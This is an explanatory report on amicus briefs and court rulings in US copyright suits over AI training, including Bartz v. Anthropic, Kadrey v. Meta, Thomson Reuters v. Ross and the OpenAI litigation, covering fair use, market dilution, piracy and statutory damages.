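Critics attribute this to money or ideology. *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech* (Pedigo, 2025) calls Chamber of Progress "Google-backed". In 2024 the newsletter Disconnect argued that libertarian politics had led anti-copyright activists who once fought the film and music industries to defend "some of the biggest and most exploitative companies in the world". The quarrel predates the AI cases. *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (Silicon Flatirons, 2026) reports that the film studios' trade group once accused Gigi Sohn, then president of Public Knowledge, and the lawyer Fred von Lohmann of being "professional apologists for online theft". Sohn replied in 2011 that the industry exaggerated the cost of infringement and ignored the evidence.

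The money explanation fits Chamber of Progress well. Dayen points out that three of its current or former backers, Meta, Google and Midjourney, were defendants in copyright suits. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used to lobby for Google, and several colleagues and board members worked with him there. Leaked emails showed continuing coordination with the company. The group did not answer Dayen's request for comment. It routinely says in its press releases, including *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition*, that corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it keeps to its principles when they disagree.

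That reply is not very reassuring, because a partner without a veto can still stop paying if it dislikes a position. But Chamber of Progress is open about its ties to the industry. It told the court in *Mosaic* that it was a technology coalition and that many of its partners develop or use generative AI. Its critics have interests too. Pedigo works for Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group that supported the plaintiffs in *OpenAI*.

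Money is a much weaker explanation for the position of EFF and the libraries, because they held it before the AI companies existed. The American Library Association supported Sony in the Betamax case, and EFF's lawyers represented StreamCast in *Grokster*. EFF thinks developers have the better legal argument about training. It accepts that creators have "a legitimate gripe" but doubts that expanding copyright is the right remedy.

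Technology companies can influence amicus filings without changing anyone's mind by donating to groups that already agree with them, which can then afford to file more often. Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, both acknowledge donations from technology companies. A fair test would measure how often such groups file when their donors' interests conflict with their own principles. Nobody appears to have done this for the AI cases.

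The most awkward document for EFF is the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in *Mosaic*. In it, EFF tells the judge that it brings an "underrepresented perspective" and speaks for people other than commercial stakeholders, but the next paragraph introduces a co-signer funded by commercial stakeholders. EFF's lawyers acted for both groups, so EFF probably had considerable control over the text, and the partnership does not show that anyone paid EFF to agree. But a reader cannot separate EFF's views from what suited its partner, and Chamber of Progress gains from signing with a better-known public interest group. The two filed separately in *OpenAI* two months later.

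The *Mosaic* brief also cites ProPublica's use of AI in its investigations as an example of how the technology benefits the public. By the end of October, ProPublica was supporting the plaintiffs in *OpenAI*. A newsroom can consistently use AI and want AI companies to pay for its articles, but ProPublica's filing shows the risk of speaking for others who can file their own briefs.

### Safety groups and the missing researchers

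The cases on chatbot harm attract a different mix of organizations. FIRE, a free speech group that began by defending students and professors, supported Character.AI's request for an early appeal in *Garcia*. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief in the same case on how the First Amendment applies to chatbot output. None of the three is a child safety or AI safety organization.

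In December 2024 Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety rules, asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode for information about its funding and any connection with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, denied that Musk funded the group. OpenAI was making an accusation about funding that critics usually make against the AI industry's allies. A subpoena burdens a small nonprofit much more than a hostile article does, and might discourage similar groups from filing.

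Organizations that mainly research AI safety have not yet appeared in the copyright cases, at least among the dozens of filers that Hendrix names in *OpenAI*. The closest is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a policy group that filed without declaring a side. Safety groups have little reason to file, because whether a developer owes authors money has limited direct bearing on whether its models are dangerous, and a small research group has better uses for its lawyers' time.

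But the judges in these cases do have technical questions that such researchers could help answer, such as how much of its training text a model retains. At present the parties' allies choose which studies to mention. The publishers in *Concord* cited the Stanford and Yale work on memorization, while EFF and Chamber of Progress cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study finding that many AI-generated images cannot be traced to any training image. The findings are compatible, since one concerns text and the other images, but a judge would have to work that out from briefs that each argue for one side.

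Safety groups have put more effort into legislation than into court cases. Encode and the political arms of the Center for AI Safety and the Economic Security Project sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Groups that want developers to test models before release have good reason to start with legislators, because a judge in a copyright suit cannot order such tests.

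## The first rulings on training AI with books, 2023 to 2025

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether an AI company may train a language model on books without the authors' permission. Anthropic won on training in *Bartz*, and Meta did in *Kadrey*. But the judges disagreed about pirated copies and about whether books written by AI can harm authors in a way that copyright law recognizes. *Bartz* settled before an appeals court could rule on either point.

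### How the two suits reached summary judgment

*Kadrey* began in July 2023. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, eventually joined the suit over Meta's Llama models. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Meta obtained the books. Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights, and only one quoted a price. Meta then downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that give away books whether or not they are under copyright. The downloads included at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

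Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files from both sources in a permanent "research library", from which its engineers picked books for training.

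Both suits were proposed class actions, and both companies asked for a ruling on fair use before the judge decided whether to allow a class. Chhabria explained that a company that wins early avoids expensive class proceedings, but its win binds only the named plaintiffs, so every other author can still sue. Meta's win therefore covered only thirteen people. Anthropic also sought an early ruling, and it lost in part while the request for a class was still pending.

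### Six briefs in *Kadrey*

On April 1, 2025, Judge Chhabria agreed to accept amicus briefs, and six arrived by the middle of the month. EFF and four law professors supported Meta. Ten other law professors, the Copyright Alliance, AAP and STM supported the authors. No technology trade group filed a brief.

*Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors* (Sag, Said, Silbey and colleagues, 2025) supported Meta. The four professors disagreed about whether generative AI is good for society but agreed that copyright is the wrong tool for managing it. Courts had repeatedly allowed companies to copy whole works internally to make products that do not infringe, such as search engines and plagiarism detectors. The professors also rejected the plaintiffs' claim to lost licence fees as circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting that as harm would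 make the fourth fair use factor always favour the owner. They considered more new works "a good result from copyright's perspective", even if they compete with old ones, as long as the model's output does not itself infringe.

Atkinson, Barnett, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) supported the authors in *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors*, replying that training has no new purpose. They argued that people have always read books to gain knowledge and skill, and that no court excuses them from copyright because they learned something. Meta had described training as turning words into tokens and numerical weights. The ten professors answered that human reading could be described just as mechanically, as photons striking a retina and changing some neurons. They also argued that training uses exactly what copyright protects, an author's choice and arrangement of words, and that Meta wanted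 Llama's output to compete with the books. As evidence of competition, they cited a study that found a marked fall in demand for freelance writing after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison with human readers is risky for authors, because if a model learns as a person does, perhaps it should be as free as a person to write something new afterwards. The ten professors answered that people usually pay, directly or indirectly, for the books they learn from. That is a good reason to make Meta buy a copy, but a weaker reason to require a special licence for training.

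The Copyright Alliance (2025) relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Andy Warhol had made a silkscreen of the musician Prince from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The justices found no fair use, because both pictures were used to illustrate stories about Prince. The Alliance concluded that a court must look past training to what the model finally produces, and that even a transformative use can be unfair. The second point mattered because transformative use had become close to an automatic defence. The Alliance cited a study showing that defendants won every case from 2006 to 2010 in which the court found the use transformative.

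The remaining dispute was over piracy. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) argued that the source of Meta's copies should not affect fair use, and criticized a 1992 ruling, *Atari v. Nintendo*, that seemed to require a fair user to start with an authorized copy. EFF said publicly that some of the authors' arguments could damage other AI developers' defences. STM took the opposite view. Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* (2025) quotes its objection that under Meta's logic "anything goes in sourcing copyrighted content" if the end use is lawful.

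### Two judges, two days apart

On June 23, Alsup ruled that using books to train Claude was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text, and Alsup said the case would be different if it did. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought, on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow. But he refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those files for any future use, including files it had decided never to train on.

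The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had also compared training a model to teaching a person. Alsup used the comparison against them, writing that it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they recall a book or draw on it in their own writing.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on June 25. He cited EFF's amicus brief when he held that calling a download "piracy" does not settle whether it is fair use. He also rejected the *Atari* rule, though for his own reason, which was that the *Atari* court had misread earlier cases. He did not agree with EFF on everything. He thought that downloading from shadow libraries could count against Meta if it helped those libraries, for example by earning them advertising income, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that it did.

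Chhabria named both groups of professors and disagreed with them. He held, against the ten, that a model's search for statistical patterns differs from human reading, and that a tool anyone can use differs from teaching one student. But another passage seems to borrow from the ten professors' brief without citing it. They had distinguished *Authors Guild v. Google* by calling Google's technology "content agnostic", because it would work equally well on random letters. Chhabria used the same phrase for the same case, and added that the database would work no worse on "complete gibberish". The shared phrase and example make coincidence unlikely, although the authors' own lawyers may also have used them. The passage supported his finding that the second factor, the nature of the work, favoured the authors. He gave that factor little weight, so even if the professors supplied the reasoning, it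 did not affect who won.

The two judges agreed that authors could not claim lost fees for training licences as market harm. Kilpatrick, a law firm, quotes Alsup's view that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit that market. The four professors had argued for this result, but Chhabria relied on earlier rulings and did not credit them. The judges disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought downloading books to train a model had the same purpose as the training, and he noted that he disagreed with Alsup.

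### What market dilution means

Market dilution is the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding their market, even when no output copies their text. Chhabria distinguished it from two other kinds of harm, both of which he rejected in *Kadrey*: a model reproducing the book itself, and the loss of licence fees. On reproduction, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract training text.

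Chhabria wrote that the right comparison for measuring lost sales is with a world in which developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books. Suppose a gardening guide sells 1,000 copies a year, and its sales drop to 600 after people use a language model to produce hundreds of rival guides, none of which copies a sentence from it. If a weaker model trained only on out-of-copyright books would have cut sales to 700 anyway, the copying is responsible for 100 of the 400 lost sales.

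He expected the effect to vary. Readers who want Agatha Christie's novels will still buy them, but a flood of AI-generated mysteries might keep the next Christie from being noticed. He thought news articles and practical guides were more exposed than distinctive novels.

The four professors thought that sales lost to competing AI-written books should not count, because copyright protects an author's expression, not their sales. A better-organized telephone directory can ruin an older one without infringing it. Chhabria replied that someone who buys an AI romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other, and that the model writes better romances because it trained on authors' expression. Alsup had dismissed the concern on June 23, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works. Chhabria called this analogy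 "inapt" because one person with a model can generate countless works. His argument that competition from works that copy nothing is a copyright harm depends on the link between the expression a model trained on and the quality of what it writes, since scale only affects the size of the harm.

The theory did not help the thirteen authors, who had not mentioned it in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta produced expert evidence that Llama 3's release had no visible effect on their sales, they pointed briefly to an expert's account of AI-written books appearing on Amazon. They did not show that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with theirs, how many sales they had lost, or how much training on copyrighted books had contributed. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but predicted that authors with better evidence would often win. Goodwin's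 *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) calls that prediction dicta, which meant other judges were free to ignore it. Technology groups were still fighting the theory in 2026.

### Where the theory came from

The ten professors' brief may have helped Chhabria see the problem of competition from AI output, but it does not contain the legal argument he adopted. It reached him on April 11, almost three weeks before the hearing, and it stressed that competition. It never uses the word "dilution" and has no section on the fourth factor. The professors used competition to argue about Meta's purpose, under the first factor. Chhabria found no sign that Meta had built Llama in order to produce competing books, and in a footnote he referred readers to his discussion of the same competition under the fourth factor.

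The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress and the courts on copyright, is a better match in substance. In a report on AI training released on May 9, 2025, it argued that AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind, and that this should count under the fourth factor. The report followed a public inquiry to which Meta and OpenAI had both sent comments in 2023. Chhabria ruled more than six weeks after the report's release and never mentioned it. This is weak evidence that the report did not influence him. A judge might have preferred not to cite it because the office had issued only a pre-publication version and President Trump dismissed the office's director the day after the release.

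Chhabria had the idea before the report came out. At the hearing on May 1, eight days earlier, he repeatedly asked whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that he also said his ruling would depend on the market for the authors' books. The report could still have given him a name for the theory, or more confidence in it.

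When Chhabria defined the theory, the only published work he credited was a 2024 article by Matthew Sag, one of the four professors on Meta's side. Sag had distinguished "direct" from "indirect" substitution to argue that the indirect kind should not count. Chhabria used the distinction but rejected Sag's conclusion. The four professors' brief cites the same article several times, including a page just before the ones Chhabria used, so that brief may have led him to the terms, although his theory went against Meta's position. He could also have found them in the report by the authors' expert, who had briefly discussed indirect substitution.

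Chhabria himself is therefore the most likely author of the theory as it appears in *Kadrey*. He had at least three sources for parts of it, but none of the amici can show that they supplied all of it.

### The class appeal and the settlement in *Bartz*

After his fair use ruling, Alsup allowed the *Bartz* authors to represent the owners of books in two of the pirate collections. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to hear an immediate appeal of that decision under Rule 23(f). It also asked Alsup to permit an early appeal of his ruling on the pirated books.

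The technology trade groups that had stayed out of *Kadrey* now joined the case. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the decision could become a "template" for similar classes against other AI developers, according to MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*. The two library associations, Authors Alliance, EFF and Public Knowledge filed a joint brief on August 7, according to Library Copyright Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Amicus Brief* (2025). They argued that the class would force Anthropic to settle, leaving important questions about authors' rights and AI unresolved.

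The pressure comes from statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. The Copyright Act generally sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic had pirated six books by the three named authors, but it told the Ninth Circuit that the class might include up to seven million claimants. The settlement covered only about 500,000 works, mainly because many of the files were duplicates or lacked a timely copyright registration.

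| Number of works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $4,500 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| 500,000 | $375 million | $15 billion | $75 billion |
| 7 million | $5.25 billion | $210 billion | $1.05 trillion |

Anthropic could have afforded to lose at trial against three authors and then appeal. But with a class covering 500,000 works, even a 2% chance of the maximum award had an expected cost of $1.5 billion. Alsup put the annual revenue from Claude at over $1 billion, and an award in the tens of billions could have bankrupted the company. A company that loses at trial also usually has to post a bond for the amount it owes to delay payment during an appeal. Even with a strong argument on appeal, Anthropic might have been unable to risk waiting to make it.

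This supports the amici's narrower point that a case can become too expensive to appeal, but it does not make the class unfair. The possible damages were huge partly because Anthropic had copied so many books, and few authors would pay for their own federal lawsuit over one title.

The parties agreed to settle later in August, before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to take the appeal, so we can't know whether the briefs would have persuaded it. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, four times the usual statutory minimum. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the deal resolved only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works, so it did not license future training.

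The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could set a precedent by deciding it. The authors gave up their chance to challenge Alsup's ruling that training is fair use, and Anthropic gave up its chance to challenge his ruling on the pirated library. District court rulings do not bind other judges, so the next judge in San Francisco with a similar case could follow Alsup on piracy and Chhabria on market dilution, or the reverse.

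## The first appeal on AI training: Thomson Reuters v. Ross, 2025 to 2026

The first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit in Philadelphia held that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by using summaries of court rulings to train a legal search tool. Amici filed 22 briefs in the appeal, but the trial judge had reached the same result on much the same grounds seven months before the first brief was filed.

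### Twenty-five thousand memos

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. Each headnote appears above the opinion and links to the passage it summarizes.

In the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross used Westlaw's headnotes. Three computer science students founded Ross to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy for free. To train it, Ross hired a firm called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes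 to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Suppose a headnote states that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days of the end of a lease. The memo writer turns this into a question about when a landlord must return a deposit, then adds the passage Westlaw links to the headnote, marked "great", and some weaker passages. The program learned from thousands of such examples which passages answer which questions. A customer who asked about deposits would see passages from judges' opinions but never a headnote. The system wrote no text of its own, so it was not generative.

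Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year. Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily in the Delaware district court, presided over the case. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of February 11, Bibas (2025) revised his own 2023 ruling. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching memo questions and court opinions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so different from the court opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. He then postponed the trial and certified both questions for an interlocutory appeal, and three of his Third Circuit colleagues reviewed his ruling.

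### Two rounds of briefs

The docket list in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* confirms that ten amicus briefs supported Ross and twelve supported Thomson Reuters. LawNext first counted nine for Thomson Reuters, then corrected its article to twelve. The list's author joined one of the briefs for Ross, but the list matches LawNext's corrected count.

Ross filed its main brief on September 22, 2025, and its ten supporters had filed by September 29. Thomson Reuters filed on November 19, its twelve supporters had filed by November 26, and Ross replied in December. Thomson Reuters's supporters could respond to Ross's because they filed later. Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues' *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (2025), from fifteen law professors, replies to arguments by "Ross and its amici".

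Matthew Sag, who had supported Meta in *Kadrey*, signed a brief for Ross, and Robert Brauneis, who had supported the authors in that case, signed the fifteen professors' brief. Five film studios, including Disney, Universal and Sony's film studio, filed a joint brief for Thomson Reuters. Disney and Universal had sued Sony over the Betamax in 1976.

### Who owns a summary of the law

Several of Ross's supporters relied on the Supreme Court's statement in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) that "no one can own the law." Judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) argued that largely factual summaries of judges' opinions should be free of copyright too. Its five co-signers included Public.Resource.Org, the group that won the 2020 case. Heather Meeker, a software licensing lawyer, filed alone and relied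 partly on the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. A writer stating a rule about rental deposits, for example, has little choice of words.

Thomson Reuters's supporters answered that the 2020 decision depends on who wrote the text. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and six other standards organizations pointed out that the editors who write headnotes work for a private company, not a court. These groups write technical standards, such as fire codes, that governments often adopt as law, and they pay for the work largely by selling and licensing copies. They worried that a ruling for Ross would threaten that income.

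One of the six, ASTM International, was also suing UpCodes, a company that puts building codes online. In May 2026 both Ross and Thomson Reuters filed extra briefs about that lawsuit. ASTM may therefore have affected the appeal more through its own lawsuit than as an amicus.

The most useful brief on editorial work came from RELX, which owns Westlaw's competitor LexisNexis and had its own headnotes to protect. The brief described how lawyers read each opinion, pick out the issues, write summaries and sort them by topic. It also said that LexisNexis and Westlaw often produce different headnotes for the same case. This is good evidence against the merger argument, since two sets of editors could hardly differ so much if the law dictated the wording. It is weaker evidence about any single headnote, because Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, so some headnotes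 are bound to be close to quotations. Bibas's comparison partly addressed this problem, because the wording of the 2,243 headnotes he selected could be told apart from the judge's.

### Copying that customers never see

Ross's other main defence was intermediate copying, which means copying a work while making a product that doesn't contain it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied whole Sega programs to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console, and the court found this fair. The Authors Alliance (2025) argued that the same principle should cover AI training. Ross trained its software on headnotes that Westlaw had written for people to read, and Ross's customers saw only judicial opinions, which anyone may copy.

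The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed that the court treat copying for training as fair if the developer kept the copies private and took only what the training needed. A copyright owner could object only if the result replaced the expression in the work. The rule would have protected many developers besides Ross.

The film studios replied that the companies in the older cases had to copy code to make their products work with someone else's, but Ross did not have to copy headnotes. They said Ross could have paid lawyers to write questions directly from the opinions, which were free, but used the headnotes as a shortcut. The fifteen professors added that copyright covers making copies, whether or not the final product infringes. They cited *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which the court rejected an oil company's argument that it could make internal copies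 of journal articles because its scientists wanted only the facts.

Some of the disagreement was about where to look for Ross's purpose. Abraham Kang, a lawyer and technologist, and Kunal Patel, a machine learning engineer, told the court to look at the moment of training, when Ross turned text into lists of numbers called vectors. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, answered that this merely stores the same editorial choices in a different format. Iwry's answer seems right, since every computer turns text into numbers, but it doesn't settle whether training a search engine is a new purpose. That depends on how broadly a court defines the headnotes' purpose. Ross's purpose was nearly identical if headnotes are for "helping lawyers find relevant passages", but quite different if they are for "informing a reader".

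### Start-ups and licences

Six smaller legal research and technology organizations, including Trellis Research, Paxton AI and the nonprofit Free Law Project, filed a brief supporting Ross as Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). A Stanford law clinic helped them. LawNext quotes their warning that a ruling against Ross would keep "the current few major players" dominant. RELX replied that it and Thomson Reuters are "ardent competitors", which the Copyright Alliance considers a clear answer to the claim that copyright would create a monopoly.

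Competition between two large publishers is a weak reply to the start-ups, because both publishers can still benefit from a rule that makes it harder for a third to enter. The better reply is that anyone may still use the court opinions themselves. A new company would have to pay for the editorial work, which is expensive, but so did Thomson Reuters.

RELX made its own prediction that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them, and that small firms and people without lawyers would suffer most. Nobody had tested either prediction.

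The publishers concentrated on licensing. The Association of American Publishers listed more than 40 announced deals in which AI companies pay for text. It valued the market at $6 billion and projected that it would reach $52.4 billion by 2035. The Phoenix Center, a research group, argued that Ross's request for a licence to Westlaw's content, which Thomson Reuters refused, had helped to prove that such a market exists.

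Most of the publishers' deals came after Ross closed in 2021, so they are poor evidence of the market when Ross copied the headnotes. They are better evidence that a market was likely to develop, which also counts under the fourth fair use factor. But the circularity objection from *Kadrey* still applies, and Ross's amici again argued that courts should not count lost licence fees. Bibas had counted the possible market for training data against Ross, but the two San Francisco judges later refused to count such a market against Anthropic and Meta.

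Other briefs had little to do with legal research. The record companies and music publishers told the court that streaming services were receiving more than 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day. The News/Media Alliance warned about chatbots that fetch current news articles to answer questions. Ross's software could neither generate music nor fetch news. These groups were probably writing for the judges who would later cite the decision, and they wanted the Third Circuit to avoid any language that might help generative AI companies.

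### The trade groups plan for a loss

Three technology trade groups, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, filed in support of Ross but also prepared for it to lose. They stressed that Ross's software was "very different from the generative AI models" in other lawsuits and asked the court not to decide anything about those models by accident. Members such as Google and Amazon had little to gain if Ross won, since it had already closed, but a broad ruling against it could have hurt them in their own cases.

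Another brief for Ross undermined this request. In it, Randy Goebel, a computing professor at the University of Alberta, and Larry Ullman, a programming author, called the distinction between generative and non-generative AI scientifically wrong. They argued that Ross's system was generative in the sense that mattered, because training built a kind of "brain" that could analyse case law. Lawyers who recruit amici try to prevent such conflicts, so this one suggests that nobody closely coordinated all ten briefs.

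Ross itself linked the case to national security. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) describes a letter it sent to the court in March. Ross argued that Anthropic's new filings against the Defense Department confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, since the government relies heavily on AI models and those models need training data. The argument concerned other companies' products, because Ross's own tool had found court opinions for lawyers and had been off the market for five years. Ross later also cited the Justice Department's fair use filing in the OpenAI case. Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

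### "No more than an ordinary copyright case"

At the hearing on June 11, 2026, the judges spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use*, took this as a sign that the court might be willing to decide the fair use question. It could have avoided the question by ruling that the headnotes had no copyright, as many of Ross's amici wanted.

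The court decided both questions for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had presented the case as one about the future of AI legal technology, but that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires. Ross had used them for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters's and hoped to compete directly with it. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train an AI search function, which made it harder to argue that machine training was outside Westlaw's purposes.

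The opinion's introduction and statement of facts cite no amicus, even on subjects the amici had covered at length. The description of how editors write headnotes comes from Thomson Reuters's guidelines in the trial record, not from RELX. A footnote explains machine learning in a few plain sentences without citing anyone, although Goebel and Ullman, Kang and Patel, and Iwry had all sent the court technical explanations.

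One amicus argument clearly failed. Three academics, Brian Frye, Jess Miers and Mateusz Blaszczyk, had argued that copyright in the Key Number System, Westlaw's scheme for sorting legal topics, expired decades ago. Bibas had certified a question about whether that system was original, but Ross never contested the point in its own briefs, so the Third Circuit treated the issue as forfeited and did not address it.

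On several points the decision does agree with amici. In each case an earlier source could have supplied the same idea.

| Point in the decision | Amici who argued it | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| The headnotes are original enough for copyright | RELX, Copyright Alliance, ANSI | Bibas's ruling of February 2025 |
| Ross's purpose was too close to Westlaw's | Film studios, fifteen professors | Bibas's ruling of February 2025 |
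| Ordinary copyright principles apply to new technology | Film studios | A Third Circuit ruling of 1986 on computer programs |
| Ross's system was not generative AI | CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice | Bibas's ruling of February 2025 |

The trade groups can't claim much of the credit for the limit in the last row, because the trial judge, the winner and the loser's own supporters all favoured it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, which is close to what the trade groups had requested. But Bibas, the trial judge, had expressly limited his own ruling in the same way, as Bondy notes in *Fair use defense failed in Thomson Reuters v Ross*. Thomson Reuters also told the Third Circuit that its dispute differed from others over AI training, as Hughes (2025) reports in *Thomson Reuters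 blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. As the winning party, it had little reason to ask for more than it needed.

### How far the ruling reaches

The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York and California, where most of the large AI companies are defending copyright suits.

The Copyright Alliance's reading is clear from the title of a post by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The case for this view is that Ross lost even though its product never showed users a headnote or wrote anything of its own, while a chatbot that writes articles, lyrics or stories can compete much more directly with the works it trained on. The ruling also makes it harder to argue that training is always transformative, whatever the product is for.

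The opposite reading depends on how closely Ross's product matched Westlaw. Both companies sold legal research to the same customers, and Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, most of which don't compete with any particular book. On this reading, the companies most at risk are those whose products do the same job as their sources, such as a news service built on other publishers' articles. A novelist suing over a general model would still have to show harm like the market dilution Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey*.

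The narrower reading fits the opinion better, because the opinion gives direct competition and similar purpose as its reasons. But lawyers can use the same reasoning in cases with different facts, and Law360 reports that copyright lawyers expected it to be tested almost immediately.

The limit did not reassure all of Ross's supporters. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said the decision exposes AI developers to severe liability. Ross therefore agrees with the Copyright Alliance that the decision matters well beyond legal research, though for a different reason, since a company asking a higher court to step in has to show that its case is important.

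### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

Ross first said it would go to the Supreme Court, but on October 7 it told the Third Circuit that it would ask for en banc rehearing. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross asked for three more weeks to file because the issues were complex and no appeals court had addressed them. Thomson Reuters did not object, and the clerk extended the deadline to November 3. Ross's petition argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

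*AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused the request on December 2. Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court and would normally have 90 days from the refusal, until early March 2027, to do so.

The chances of Supreme Court review are probably not good. No other appeals court has ruled on AI training, so the justices have no disagreement between courts to resolve. The case is also unfinished, since Bibas postponed the trial to allow the appeal. Amicus briefs might improve the odds, judging by Caldeira and Wright's study of petitions.

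AI companies may not want to support Supreme Court review. Ross copied a competitor's work to build a rival product, so its case is an unattractive test for developers of general-purpose models. If the justices took the case and affirmed, their reasoning would apply in those developers' own cases. Even briefs opposing review seem to make review more likely, so a company that would prefer the Court to hear a different case first might do best to file nothing.

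## The 56 briefs in the OpenAI copyright case, 2026

On November 6, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan accepted 56 amicus briefs on whether OpenAI and Microsoft may train AI models on books and news articles without permission. Kang thinks that number is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Stein's decision will not bind other judges, but it will apply to more than a dozen lawsuits. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which decided *Authors Guild v. Google*.

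### Who sued and who filed

The case is a multidistrict litigation (MDL), formed in April 2025 from suits that news organizations and authors had filed in several districts. The authors, who include George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, want to represent a class of book copyright owners, but Judge Stein has not yet certified one. The digital publisher Ziff Davis is suing on its own. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, though many of the works may not qualify.

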